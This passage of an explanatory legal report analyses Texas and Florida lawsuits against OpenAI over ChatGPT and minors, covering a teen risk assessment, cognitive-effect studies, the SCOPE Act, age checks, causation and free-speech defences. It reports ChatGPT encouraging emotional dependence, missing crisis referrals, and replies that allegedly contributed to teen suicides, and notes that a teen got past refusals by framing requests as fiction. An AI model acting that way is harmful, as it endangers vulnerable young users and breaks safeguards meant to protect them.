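*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, covers only OpenAI's product, unlike the companion surveys. On 7 October, 16 days before Texas sued, the institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August as a set of prompts, filters and settings for accounts it believes belong to teenagers.

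Testers posing as teenagers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after it. Child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a referral, such as to a crisis line or a doctor. ChatGPT gave one in 77 per cent of these cases before the launch and 74 per cent after it. The institute rates each harm by its severity and likelihood and doesn't average its scores across categories. ChatGPT's poor record on crisis referrals was enough for the worst rating on safety. It received "High risk", one level better, on support for human connection, the category closest to dependence.

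The testers also sent 168 prompts about everyday matters such as friendship and feelings, and got mostly the same answers as before the launch. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it took the concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." When asked whether they could talk all night, it agreed but added a note about sleep. It reliably suggested turning to a trusted adult when another person posed a risk to the teenager, but rarely did so when the worry was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised reminders to take a break. The testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split into several chats.

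ChatGPT handled romance better, refusing romantic and sexual role play when testers asked for it openly and telling a tester with a crush on it that it could not return the feeling. It also encouraged teenagers in crisis to speak to a trusted adult more often than it had before the launch.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) involved no real teenagers. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, and the institute did not measure how closely its scorers agreed. The institute reports that its funding comes from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it tests.

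The comparison with OpenAI's announcement may be the most useful part for Texas. In that announcement, two months before the lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT should not "encourage emotional dependence" in teenagers or imply to them that it has feelings. Anyone can test that statement. OpenAI can reply that "should" describes an aim, and that telling a teenager they needn't stop chatting is not the same as encouraging dependence. But under the attorney general's reading of the DTPA, Texas would not have to find a child who became dependent.

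### Less effort or a lost skill

People can put less effort into a task without losing the ability to do it. To show that users have lost a skill, researchers have to test them without the chatbot, preferably some time later, and compare them with people who did not use one. Most of the research that Florida cites does not use this method.

The best known of these studies is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. Over several months, 54 adults from universities around Boston wrote essays in three sessions while electrodes recorded their brain activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used neither. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not quote correctly from the essay they had written, which is the source of the 83 per cent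 figure in Florida's complaint. One would expect both results if ChatGPT did much of the writing.

Only a fourth session tested for longer-lasting effects. Nine people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and their brain connectivity was still weaker than that of people who had written unaided from the start. The sample was very small, and the comparison group had more practice writing unaided. The researchers asked journalists not to describe their findings as brain damage.

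Two other studies measured effort or the quality of one piece of work. Matthias Stadler and colleagues (2024) had 91 university students research the safety of sunscreen ingredients with either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users found the task easier but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft, surveyed 319 office workers, who described 936 times they had used AI. The more they trusted the AI, the less critical thinking they reported doing. Florida quotes the paper's warning about "diminished skill for independent problem-solving", but the warning was a concern about the future, and the survey did not test anyone's skills.

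Florida also cites a Brookings Institution report as evidence of a link between ChatGPT and memory loss. The finding appears to come from a survey of university students in Pakistan, who rated their own memory.

Florida could have cited a stronger experiment. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students maths practice with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores even more and did not significantly lower exam scores. This is good causal evidence about minors, though it shows that students failed to learn something new, not that they lost a skill they already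 had.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, had a similar result with adults. They asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz straight after the task, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code. The experiment didn't measure how long the difference would last.

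According to Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 70 per cent of teenagers use AI for schoolwork, and nearly two thirds of those let it do some of the thinking. That would be a little under half of all teenagers, but the survey relied on their own accounts and did not measure any loss of ability. Some children may also use AI because they already struggle and need more help. In the group's March survey, 56 per cent of children who had trouble concentrating on assignments used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45 per cent of the rest.

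OpenAI's Study mode is meant to give hints and questions instead of solutions, like the tutor that did no harm in Turkey. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that the mode usually worked if a student wanted it to, but ChatGPT for Teens often added a "Show me the answer" button, which OpenAI said gave teenagers agency over how they learn. When Study mode was off, ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 homework requests, though it first suggested Study mode in 91 per cent of them. Before the launch, it had completed about 80 per cent of assignments.

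### Benefits to young users and OpenAI's reply

Chatbots can also help young people learn. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) offered secondary school pupils six weeks of after-school English lessons using a chatbot based on GPT-4, with guidance from teachers. In a test afterwards, those offered the lessons scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than those who were not, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Part of the gain may have come from the extra lessons and the teachers' guidance, because the comparison group got neither.

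The evidence of emotional benefit is weaker. Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in 2025. About 13 per cent had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93 per cent of those users found it somewhat or very helpful. But a flattering answer can also feel helpful, and the survey didn't measure whether the advice was sound or whether anyone's health improved.

When Florida sued, OpenAI replied that minors need "significant protection" and that it had built this into its products, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). It pointed to more protective settings for teenagers, software that estimates users' ages and tools for parents. That reply is mostly about harmful content and supervision, and does not address the claim that using ChatGPT for homework weakens a student's thinking.

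Klibanoff reports that Texas wants to ban minors from ChatGPT, but this evidence does not support an order that broad. A ban would prevent minors from depending on ChatGPT or using it for shortcuts, but it would also take away the tutoring, and teenagers could switch to another company's chatbot. The Turkish experiment supports a narrower order, such as one that removes "Show me the answer" from Study mode. No comparable experiment on minors has shown which design changes would reduce emotional dependence.

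## Children's data, age checks and privacy

In its second count, under the SCOPE Act, Texas alleges that OpenAI collects personal information from users under 18 without involving a parent whose identity it has checked, and without giving parents the controls the Act requires. Paxton describes this as collecting minors' data "with no parental oversight". Smalley also mentions a claim that OpenAI has long broken state law by failing to verify identities.

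No published account of the petition mentions a leak, a sale of personal data or any specific misuse of adults' data. The closest allegation is in a line Smalley quotes, where the state's lawyers attribute OpenAI's growth to exploiting users and "leveraging their data and safety". That covers adults as well as children but describes no particular act.

Texas Attorney General Paxton could also have sued over adults' data under the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act. He cited both laws in December 2024, when he opened investigations into the chatbot company Character.AI and fourteen other firms, but he sued OpenAI under only one of them. He may have found no violation of the data privacy law to allege, or he may have wanted to avoid a delay, because that law requires him to give a company 30 days to fix a violation before he sues.

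Florida wants an order prohibiting OpenAI from collecting certain data from users under 13 without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's terms already bar children under 13, so the request mostly concerns those who use its services anyway. The SCOPE Act protects minors until they turn 18, which includes the teenagers OpenAI accepts as users.

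### What the SCOPE Act requires

The Act is chapter 509 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*. Most of its duties apply only to "known minors", meaning people the company knows are under 18. A user becomes a known minor by registering an age below 18, or when a parent tells the company the user's age, successfully disputes the registered age, or uses another power the Act gives parents.

Under the Act, a company must register a person's age before letting them open an account, and it may not let them change that age later without a reasonable review. Users only have to state their age, so a 14-year-old who enters a false birth year does not become a known minor unless a parent steps in. Texas criticises OpenAI for not verifying users' ages, but the Act requires verification only in one provision on sexual material.

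The Act requires a company to verify a person's identity and relationship to a child by a "commercially reasonable method" before that person can act as the child's parent on the service.

Texas's reported allegations closely follow Florida's. ABC 17 News quotes Florida's claim that the free version of ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism". Summaries of the Texas petition give that claim in nearly the same words. They also include an allegation that the paid version asks for users' ages but does not verify them.

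| Duty under the SCOPE Act | What Texas reportedly alleges about ChatGPT |
| --- | --- |
| Register the age of everyone who opens an account | The free version has no age check, and the paid version does not verify the age it asks for |
| Verify a parent's identity and relationship to the child | OpenAI neither requests nor checks this information |
| Collect only the data reasonably needed for the service, and use it only for the purpose of collection | ChatGPT collects minors' data without parental oversight |
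| Unless a verified parent agrees, do not share or sell a known minor's data, show targeted advertising, track precise location or allow purchases | Parents have no tool to limit sharing or sale (no actual sale alleged) |
| Let a verified parent control privacy settings and monitor and limit time spent | OpenAI does not provide the required tools |
| Let a verified parent review, download and delete the child's data | No separate allegation reported |

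The limit on how a company uses data could matter most for a chatbot. Suppose a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT about a rash. OpenAI has to process the message to answer it, but by default it may also use the message to train later models. If OpenAI collected the message to answer it, training is a different purpose, and the Act forbids that use without a verified parent's permission. OpenAI can reply that improving its models was a purpose from the start, because its privacy policy lists it. If a court accepted this, the limit would have little effect, since any company could list many purposes. Texas could still argue that OpenAI doesn't need to train on the data to provide the service, because ChatGPT works just as well for users who turn training off.

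In one respect, Texas has an easier task here than under its main DTPA count. The Act treats any violation as a deceptive practice, so the state doesn't have to point to a false advertisement. Only the attorney general can seek penalties. Parents can ask a court to declare that a company broke the law or order it to stop, but they can't recover damages or bring a class action.

### Whether the Act covers ChatGPT

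These duties apply only to services that let users interact socially with other users, create a public or semi-public profile for signing in and using the service, and post content that other users can see. A service must meet all three conditions because the Texas Legislature joined them with "and".

A private conversation with ChatGPT meets none of these conditions. The user exchanges messages with software, the account details are not public, and no other user can read the chat. If ChatGPT offered only private conversations, the SCOPE count would probably fail for this reason, however little OpenAI did to involve parents.

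But ChatGPT users can also share a conversation through a link and publish customised versions of the chatbot for others to use. In November 2025 OpenAI added group chats, in which up to 20 people talk with each other and with ChatGPT. Participants set up a short profile with a name, a username and a photograph. A group chat resembles a chat room, which the Act gives as an example of a place where users post content. The Act also defines a digital service as a whole website, application or program. Texas can therefore argue that one social feature brings the entire app under the law, including the private conversations in which teenagers disclose the most.

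OpenAI has two good replies. First, people sign in to ChatGPT with an email address or a similar account and can use it for years without creating a group chat profile. Second, the Act exempts a service that mainly provides "content primarily generated or selected by the digital service provider" if its chat or comment functions are incidental. ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model, and most people never need a group chat. The exemption appears to concern chat between people, since the Act otherwise covers only services that connect people. That reading would answer an objection Texas might raise, that chatting is the whole point of ChatGPT and so can't be incidental.

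To use the exemption, OpenAI would have to argue that it generates ChatGPT's content itself. That would weaken any later claim to protection under Section 230, the US federal law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others.

On the text alone, OpenAI seems to have the better argument. Paxton's earlier SCOPE Act cases also involved services that fit the conditions much more easily. The first was against TikTok, and Kelley Drye's *Texas AG Sues TikTok in First Lawsuit Brought Under SCOPE Act* calls it a sign that Texas will use "untested tools". The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2026) against Snap concerns Snapchat, which also exists to connect its users. Character.AI is a closer comparison, though its users can publish the characters they create, and the 2024 announcement concerned an investigation, not a lawsuit. Apparently no court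 has decided whether the Act covers a general-purpose chatbot.

Only one provision of the Act plainly applies to a private chatbot, because it covers any digital service, not just social ones. It requires a company to verify that every visitor is an adult if the company knowingly publishes material of which more than a third is obscene or sexually harmful to minors. The provision is of almost no use to Texas in this case because ChatGPT is very unlikely to reach that share. People use it mostly for things like writing, schoolwork and practical questions.

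### Which parts courts have blocked

The SCOPE Act took effect on 1 September 2024. Two days earlier, a federal judge in Austin had blocked its most demanding part, which required companies to keep known minors from seeing content that promotes suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, drug abuse, bullying or sexual exploitation. Companies would have had to maintain lists of forbidden material, filter for it and have people check the filters. In February 2025, in a second case, the judge also blocked the law's ban on targeted advertising to known minors, its ban on advertising products that are illegal for them, and its age verification rule for sexual material.

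The federal appeals court for Texas ruled on both cases on 24 July 2026. Writing for the court in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, Douglas (2026) held that Section 230 overrides the filtering requirement because it would make companies liable for how they monitor and remove other people's posts. The state had argued that it was only enforcing a duty to have a strategy, which applied whether or not a post harmed anyone. Douglas answered that this reasoning would let states turn any claim barred by Section 230 into a statutory duty. Judge James Ho disagreed in part. According to Texas Policy Research's *Fifth Circuit Blocks Key SCOPE Act Provision*, he saw the rule as regulating the companies' own choices about what to show.

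The court lifted the other three blocks without deciding that the advertising rules are lawful. Students, an advertising agency and a man who posts about bipolar disorder had challenged those rules. Douglas found they had not shown that the Act would probably lead platforms to suppress their speech, so they had no right to sue over it. An affected company could still challenge the advertising rules. The court lifted the block on age verification because the US Supreme Court had upheld a similar Texas law for pornographic websites in 2025.

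Neither judgment blocked the provisions on age registration, parent verification, data limits or parental tools. As far as the published summaries show, these are the provisions Texas is using against OpenAI, so the July ruling has little direct effect on the SCOPE count.

The count can achieve less because the blocked requirement covers suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, which are much closer to the injuries Texas describes than a missing privacy setting is. Texas wants ChatGPT to stop giving tips on suicide and eating disorders, but it will have to rely on the DTPA for that. The court's reasoning fits a chatbot less well than a social network. Douglas objected to making companies police content from third parties, whereas a filter on ChatGPT's answers would screen text that OpenAI's own model wrote. OpenAI could still raise a free speech objection, which the appeals court left undecided.

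### How OpenAI handles ages and data

OpenAI has said little about the SCOPE count. In its reply to Florida, it said it gives users the more protective version meant for minors when it is not confident about their age, according to ABC 17 News.

ChatGPT's age prediction began in January 2026. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 based on signs such as the age they gave, how long the account has existed, what times of day it is active and how its use changes. Adults mistaken for teenagers can restore the normal version by submitting a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that checks identities.

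The states' claim that the free version has no age check is therefore out of date for people with accounts, and it already was when Florida made it in June 2026. OpenAI normally asks for a date of birth when someone opens a free account, and its age prediction covers free accounts too.

The criticism was much closer to the truth for most of ChatGPT's history. From the launch in November 2022 until January 2026, OpenAI mainly relied on what users told it about their age, and Texas can seek penalties for past conduct. The criticism is still fair for ChatGPT without an account, which OpenAI has offered since April 2024, because the software has little history from which to estimate those users' ages. But the Act requires a company to register ages only when someone opens an account, so this gap may not violate it.

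Texas can also say, correctly, that age prediction isn't gatekeeping. A teenager whom the software identifies doesn't lose access but gets different settings.

The prediction could even increase OpenAI's legal duties. The Act lists ways in which a user becomes a known minor, but it does not clearly say that the list is complete. If OpenAI's software rates an account as very probably a child's, Texas could argue that the company now knows the user is a minor. OpenAI would answer that an estimate is not knowledge. If Texas won that argument, companies could avoid these duties by not looking for children among their users, which would be a bad incentive in a law meant to protect children.

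OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts when one accepts an invitation from the other. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off memory, voice and image generation, and stop OpenAI from training on the teenager's chats. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.

These controls meet some of the Act's requirements. Parents can control privacy by turning off memory and training. They can also block ChatGPT during certain hours, but the Act also requires a way to monitor and limit total time, which the original controls did not appear to include. According to ABC 17 News, Florida complains that OpenAI doesn't require a child's account to be linked to a parent's. The SCOPE Act requires the company to offer the tools to a parent it has verified, but it doesn't require linked accounts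 either.

Texas has a stronger case on verification. An accepted invitation shows only that two account holders agreed to a link, not that one is the other's parent. An older friend or an adult the child should not trust could accept the role. If the Act applies, OpenAI would have to explain why an invitation is a commercially reasonable way to establish a family relationship.

OpenAI would also have to let a verified parent review and download the child's personal information, which probably includes conversations stored under the child's account. But OpenAI designed its controls so that parents can't read their teenagers' chats, although it may alert them if it detects a serious risk. This conflict is clearer than the one over age checks, and Texas can show it from how the product works.

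OpenAI's data settings apply to adults too. Users can stop OpenAI from training on their future conversations. They can also open a temporary chat, which ChatGPT does not save to their history and OpenAI does not use for training. OpenAI says it normally deletes temporary chats, and any chats that a user erases, within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. For example, in May 2025 a federal judge in a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied to most consumer accounts, and OpenAI had to keep new chats under it until late September.

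### The privacy cost of stricter checks

A company can't limit age checks to children, because it doesn't know in advance which users are children. If a court ordered OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT, as Texas wants, the company would have to check adults' ages as well, and about three quarters of Texans are adults.

Even software that estimates ages in the background ends up requesting documents from many of them. Take, purely for illustration, a million accounts, of which 100,000 belong to minors. Suppose the software recognises 90 per cent of the minors and mistakes 10 per cent of the adults for minors. It then flags

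100,000 × 0.90 = 90,000 minors

and

900,000 × 0.10 = 90,000 adults.

Half of the flagged users are adults, who must provide a selfie or an identity document or accept a version made for teenagers. If engineers made the software more cautious, it might recognise 98 per cent of the minors but also flag 25 per cent of the adults. It would then find 8,000 more minors and flag 135,000 more adults. Mandatory identity documents would make it easier to find the 2,000 minors it still missed, but all 900,000 adults would have to provide them.

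In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord said that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. The contractor used them to review appeals about users' ages. Paxton sued Discord the following May, accusing it of exposing children to predators, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). If a court ordered stricter age checks in the lawsuit, Discord might have to collect more of these documents.

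Selfies raise a similar problem. Texas restricts how companies capture and keep facial measurements, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had used facial recognition without consent, as Smalley notes. A company that estimates ages from faces may have to handle the same sort of data. It can obtain consent, but consent means less when refusing means losing access. Age estimates from faces are also often wrong by a few years, so many people near 18 would still need to show a document.

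An outside checker can reduce these risks by telling OpenAI only whether a person is over 18, deleting the image promptly and never learning what the person asks ChatGPT. That protects users much better than storing documents linked to their conversations. But people still have to trust the checker, and some will stay away. One challenger to the SCOPE Act worried that age checks would discourage people from looking at helpful material about mental health, according to Douglas. Age checks could also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot about things they have told nobody else.

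Altman acknowledged the conflict in a September 2025 post, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wrote that OpenAI would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and might ask for identity documents in some cases or countries, which he called "a privacy compromise for adults" but considered worthwhile.

Monitoring conversations for danger creates a further conflict. To warn a parent that a teenager may be suicidal, OpenAI has to scan the teenager's messages and sometimes have a person read them. The Act has exceptions for data a company needs to prevent crime, protect security or keep harmful material from a known minor, but none clearly covers scanning a child's own messages for signs of suicide. OpenAI could argue that this is reasonably necessary to run a safe service, and a court would probably be sympathetic.

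The warning itself is harder to reconcile with the Act, because it discloses personal information about a minor. The Act forbids this without a verified parent's permission, and OpenAI has not necessarily verified the person who receives the warning. Stronger verification would help protect a teenager whose linked "parent" is someone else, but not one whose real parent is the danger, or one who confides in ChatGPT because a parent would react badly to learning that he is gay. A parent's right to download every conversation would expose the last two.

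Texas's suit also depends on stored conversations, like the ones Adam Raine's father found on his son's phone. If the people who died had used temporary chats, or if OpenAI had kept as little data as a strict reading of the Act might require, their families would have had much less evidence to bring to court.

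## The objection that users, not OpenAI, are responsible

OpenAI's defenders argue that Texas is suing a toolmaker over what a few customers did with the tool. They start with the stored conversations, which also record what the users asked for. Ikner chose to attack his own campus. Adam Raine got around some of ChatGPT's refusals by writing that he was working on a story.

Apparently nobody has yet published this argument at length against the Texas suit. OpenAI has made parts of it in court against the families, and the fullest published version concerns the shooting at Florida State University.

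### The case for blaming the user

In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), Elizabeth Nolan Brown, a journalist at the libertarian magazine Reason, offers an innocent reason for each of Ikner's questions. A hunter might ask how a gun works, and a frightened student might ask what would follow a shooting at FSU. She argues that ChatGPT gave him neutral information and no advice, and that he could have found all of it with an ordinary search. She thinks a motivated criminal would have looked elsewhere if ChatGPT had refused to answer.

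Brown also worries that if a company could be held liable for a murder because its chatbot talked to the murderer, it would start reporting anyone who asked about guns, mental health or historical violence. She expects this to cause false alarms and drive users to foreign chatbots whose makers ignore American police. She compares the suit to earlier campaigns against violent television and video games.

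In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI relies partly on its terms of use, which ban self-harm. It also argues that a full reading of Adam's chats shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

The number of users helps OpenAI too. About 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT in late 2025, and the states name only a small number of deaths among them. But harmless use by nearly everyone is not a defence in itself, because negligence law compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote the comparison as an inequality. A defendant is careless if

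*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a better safeguard would prevent ten deaths a year, and that each death counts as a loss of $13 million, roughly the value the US Department of Transportation uses. The expected loss is $130 million a year, or about 16 cents for each of 800 million users. OpenAI would be careless to leave the safeguard out if it cost less than that. The cost includes the nuisance to harmless users, which is where Brown's argument has most force, since a chatbot that refuses to discuss guns is worse for every hunter.

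More than one party can be to blame for the same harm, though people who make this objection also tend to assume otherwise. Florida prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty for Ikner, who has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS. Joshi, the widow of one of the men killed, sued both Ikner and OpenAI. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) notes that her battery claim is against Ikner alone. Texas juries in injury cases divide responsibility by percentage, so a jury could hold a gunman mostly responsible and still assign OpenAI a share if the company's conduct was a proximate cause of the deaths.

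### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Proximate cause first requires cause in fact. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had acted properly.

For the FSU shooting, this means imagining Ikner with a chatbot that refused to help. He would still have had his stepmother's guns and a student's knowledge of the campus. Brown is right that he could have looked up the rest, but the legal question is whether he would have. He asked ChatGPT about almost everything, including his hair, so a refusal or a blunt question about his plans might have made him hesitate, though nothing published so far shows that it would have. Joshi will probably struggle with this step unless discovery produces a message in which Ikner wrote that an answer had changed his plan.

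The Raines have a better argument, based on the reply that discouraged Adam from leaving something for his family to find. To prove that this reply caused his death, his parents would have to show that he would otherwise have left it out, that someone would have noticed, and that they could then have kept him safe. If each step had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be

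0.8³ ≈ 51 per cent,

which is barely enough. At 75 per cent each, it would be 42 per cent, and the argument would fail. But the family doesn't have to rely on one message. Seven months of chats give a jury other ways in which ChatGPT may have contributed.

### What OpenAI could have foreseen

The law also requires that a reasonable company would have anticipated this kind of harm, though not necessarily the particular victim or the exact course of events.

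Under product liability law, a manufacturer's liability for misuse generally depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable, and a manufacturer can't escape liability for a defect just by prohibiting the misuse in the small print. Suicide by a user who keeps talking about suicide is easily foreseeable, since OpenAI built safeguards for such users. The ban in the terms of use doesn't help OpenAI much, because a company that forbids a use has evidently thought of it. The terms help even less against Joshi, whose husband never agreed to them.

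It is harder to prove that OpenAI could have foreseen the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the federal court in September 2026 to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Joshi's lawyers claim that the conversations "cumulatively" gave reason to fear an attack, possibly at FSU, according to CyberScoop. Brown doubts this because Ikner may have asked his questions in separate sessions, and ChatGPT may not have had access to the earlier ones. Her objection is weaker for the questions he asked in the last two hours.

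The two sides are partly arguing about different duties. OpenAI could foresee that some user among hundreds of millions would plan a shooting, but not which one. That is a good reason to build a chatbot that stops helping once someone has asked about a shooting on his own campus, but it gives little reason to expect OpenAI to have called the police about Ikner, whose chats nobody at the company seems to have read. The arguments that Law360 summarises are therefore stronger against the claim that OpenAI should have warned someone than against the claim that it built the product badly.

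OpenAI's position is weaker once it knows that a particular user may be dangerous. In April 2026 a woman sued the company because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended the account when it first learned of the danger, but her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. The judge issued the order as an emergency measure and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

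### Suicide and crime as intervening acts

A defendant can also escape liability for a foreseeable harm if another person's deliberate act came between its conduct and the injury. Courts have traditionally treated suicide and violent crime as such acts. Many make an exception when the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unwatched can't defend itself by arguing that the patient chose to die.

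The Raines will want a court to see OpenAI as similar to that hospital. California's precedents help both sides. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a state appeals court accepted that a negligent defendant could be liable for a suicide if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. Like the pastors, ChatGPT isn't a licensed therapist, but the case against the pastors was mostly about what they had failed to do, whereas the Raines object to what ChatGPT wrote.

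Words alone can create liability in an extreme case. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court of Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a woman who, at 17, had pressed her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself. She knew him and wanted him to do it, and nobody has shown anything similar about the people at OpenAI.

The intervening act is a bigger problem for Joshi. Ikner attacked other people, and none of the published replies urged him to do it. Her claim of negligent entrustment is meant to avoid this problem. Such a claim normally applies to someone who hands a car or a gun to a person unfit to use it, so the user's wrongdoing is part of the claim. Rinkerman explains that Joshi's lawyers argue OpenAI could have suspended Ikner's account and did not. But a person who lends a gun is usually liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the borrower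 was dangerous, so the dispute again depends on what OpenAI knew about Ikner.

### Section 230 and who wrote the answers

Courts often dismiss lawsuits against ordinary websites under Section 230 before considering whether the website caused the harm. But Section 230 only protects a website from liability for content that others supply, and ChatGPT generates its own answers.

Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information has no immunity for it. Joshi's lawyers used this provision against OpenAI in their original complaint, before OpenAI had raised the defence. OpenAI could reply that its model learned from other people's writing and responds to the user's prompt. That reply might succeed when ChatGPT reproduces a passage from a website, but no third party wrote "You're just ready" to Zane Shamblin. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023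 that he didn't think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. Daily Journal says the law does not protect AI companies in wrongful death cases, though no appeals court appears to have decided the point.

A state can't always avoid Section 230 by framing its claim as deception. In September 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe while it offered fraudulent cryptocurrency apps, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The judge found that Section 230 barred the claims but let the plaintiffs amend them. Texas similarly accuses OpenAI of advertising a dangerous product as safe. The important difference is that outsiders wrote the apps in Google's store, while ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product.

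In February, another California judge tentatively refused to apply Section 230 to the state's claim that TikTok's features are addictive, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). If other courts do the same, Texas could pursue its claims about ChatGPT's habit-forming design even where some of the text came from third parties.

### Free speech and the product question

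The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle, because it limits damages and penalties as well as laws. Courts have often relied on it to reject suits that blamed a book, song or game for a death. The federal appeals court for Texas did so in *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), after a 14-year-old Texas boy died imitating a dangerous practice described in a magazine. The court threw out a jury's award of damages to his family because the article was not incitement, meaning speech intended and likely to produce imminent unlawful conduct.

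*Herceg* is probably OpenAI's best precedent in Texas, but it fits a chatbot imperfectly. The magazine printed the same article for every reader, while ChatGPT generated its replies to Adam Raine and Shamblin from messages in which they had described their plans. Also, nobody at OpenAI chose the wording of those replies, whereas the article had an author.

Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered that second difference in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the leading case on chatbots so far. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following long conversations with one of the service's characters. The company compared her suit to failed ones over music, films and games. In May 2025 Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's suit. She was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output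 was speech, and wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", as Futurism reports. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) rightly adds "at least for now", because she was ruling at an early stage and left the question open.

Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product, since strict liability applies to defective products and generally not to ideas. In a 2002 case over a stabbing, a federal judge in Connecticut had held that the video game *Mortal Kombat* was not a product, because the alleged harm came from its content. Conway allowed Garcia's product claims that arose from defects in the app, but not those that arose from ideas expressed in it. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app, but sycophancy is much harder to classify because it results from how engineers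 train a model and reaches the user only as words. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, so their case will probably test this distinction.

Conway's treatment of causation may be the part most useful to Texas. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway found this enough for her failure-to-warn claim to proceed. A teenager's later choice to harm himself doesn't rebut that claim, because an informed parent might have prevented the conversations altogether. Texas could similarly argue that OpenAI's assurances led parents to let their children use ChatGPT.

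The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, wanted an appeals court to review the ruling immediately. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) stresses that civil liability, like regulation, can threaten free speech. Conway refused to allow an early appeal that July, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed her reasoning.

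Judges have decided even less about OpenAI. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets one judge manage the cases together but does not decide fault. In April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother while a related state case went ahead. Courthouse News reports that he accused OpenAI of misstating the law more than once, but he was deciding only whether his court should wait. In October Joshi told the court in Florida that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court appears not to have ruled on OpenAI's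 motion by early December.

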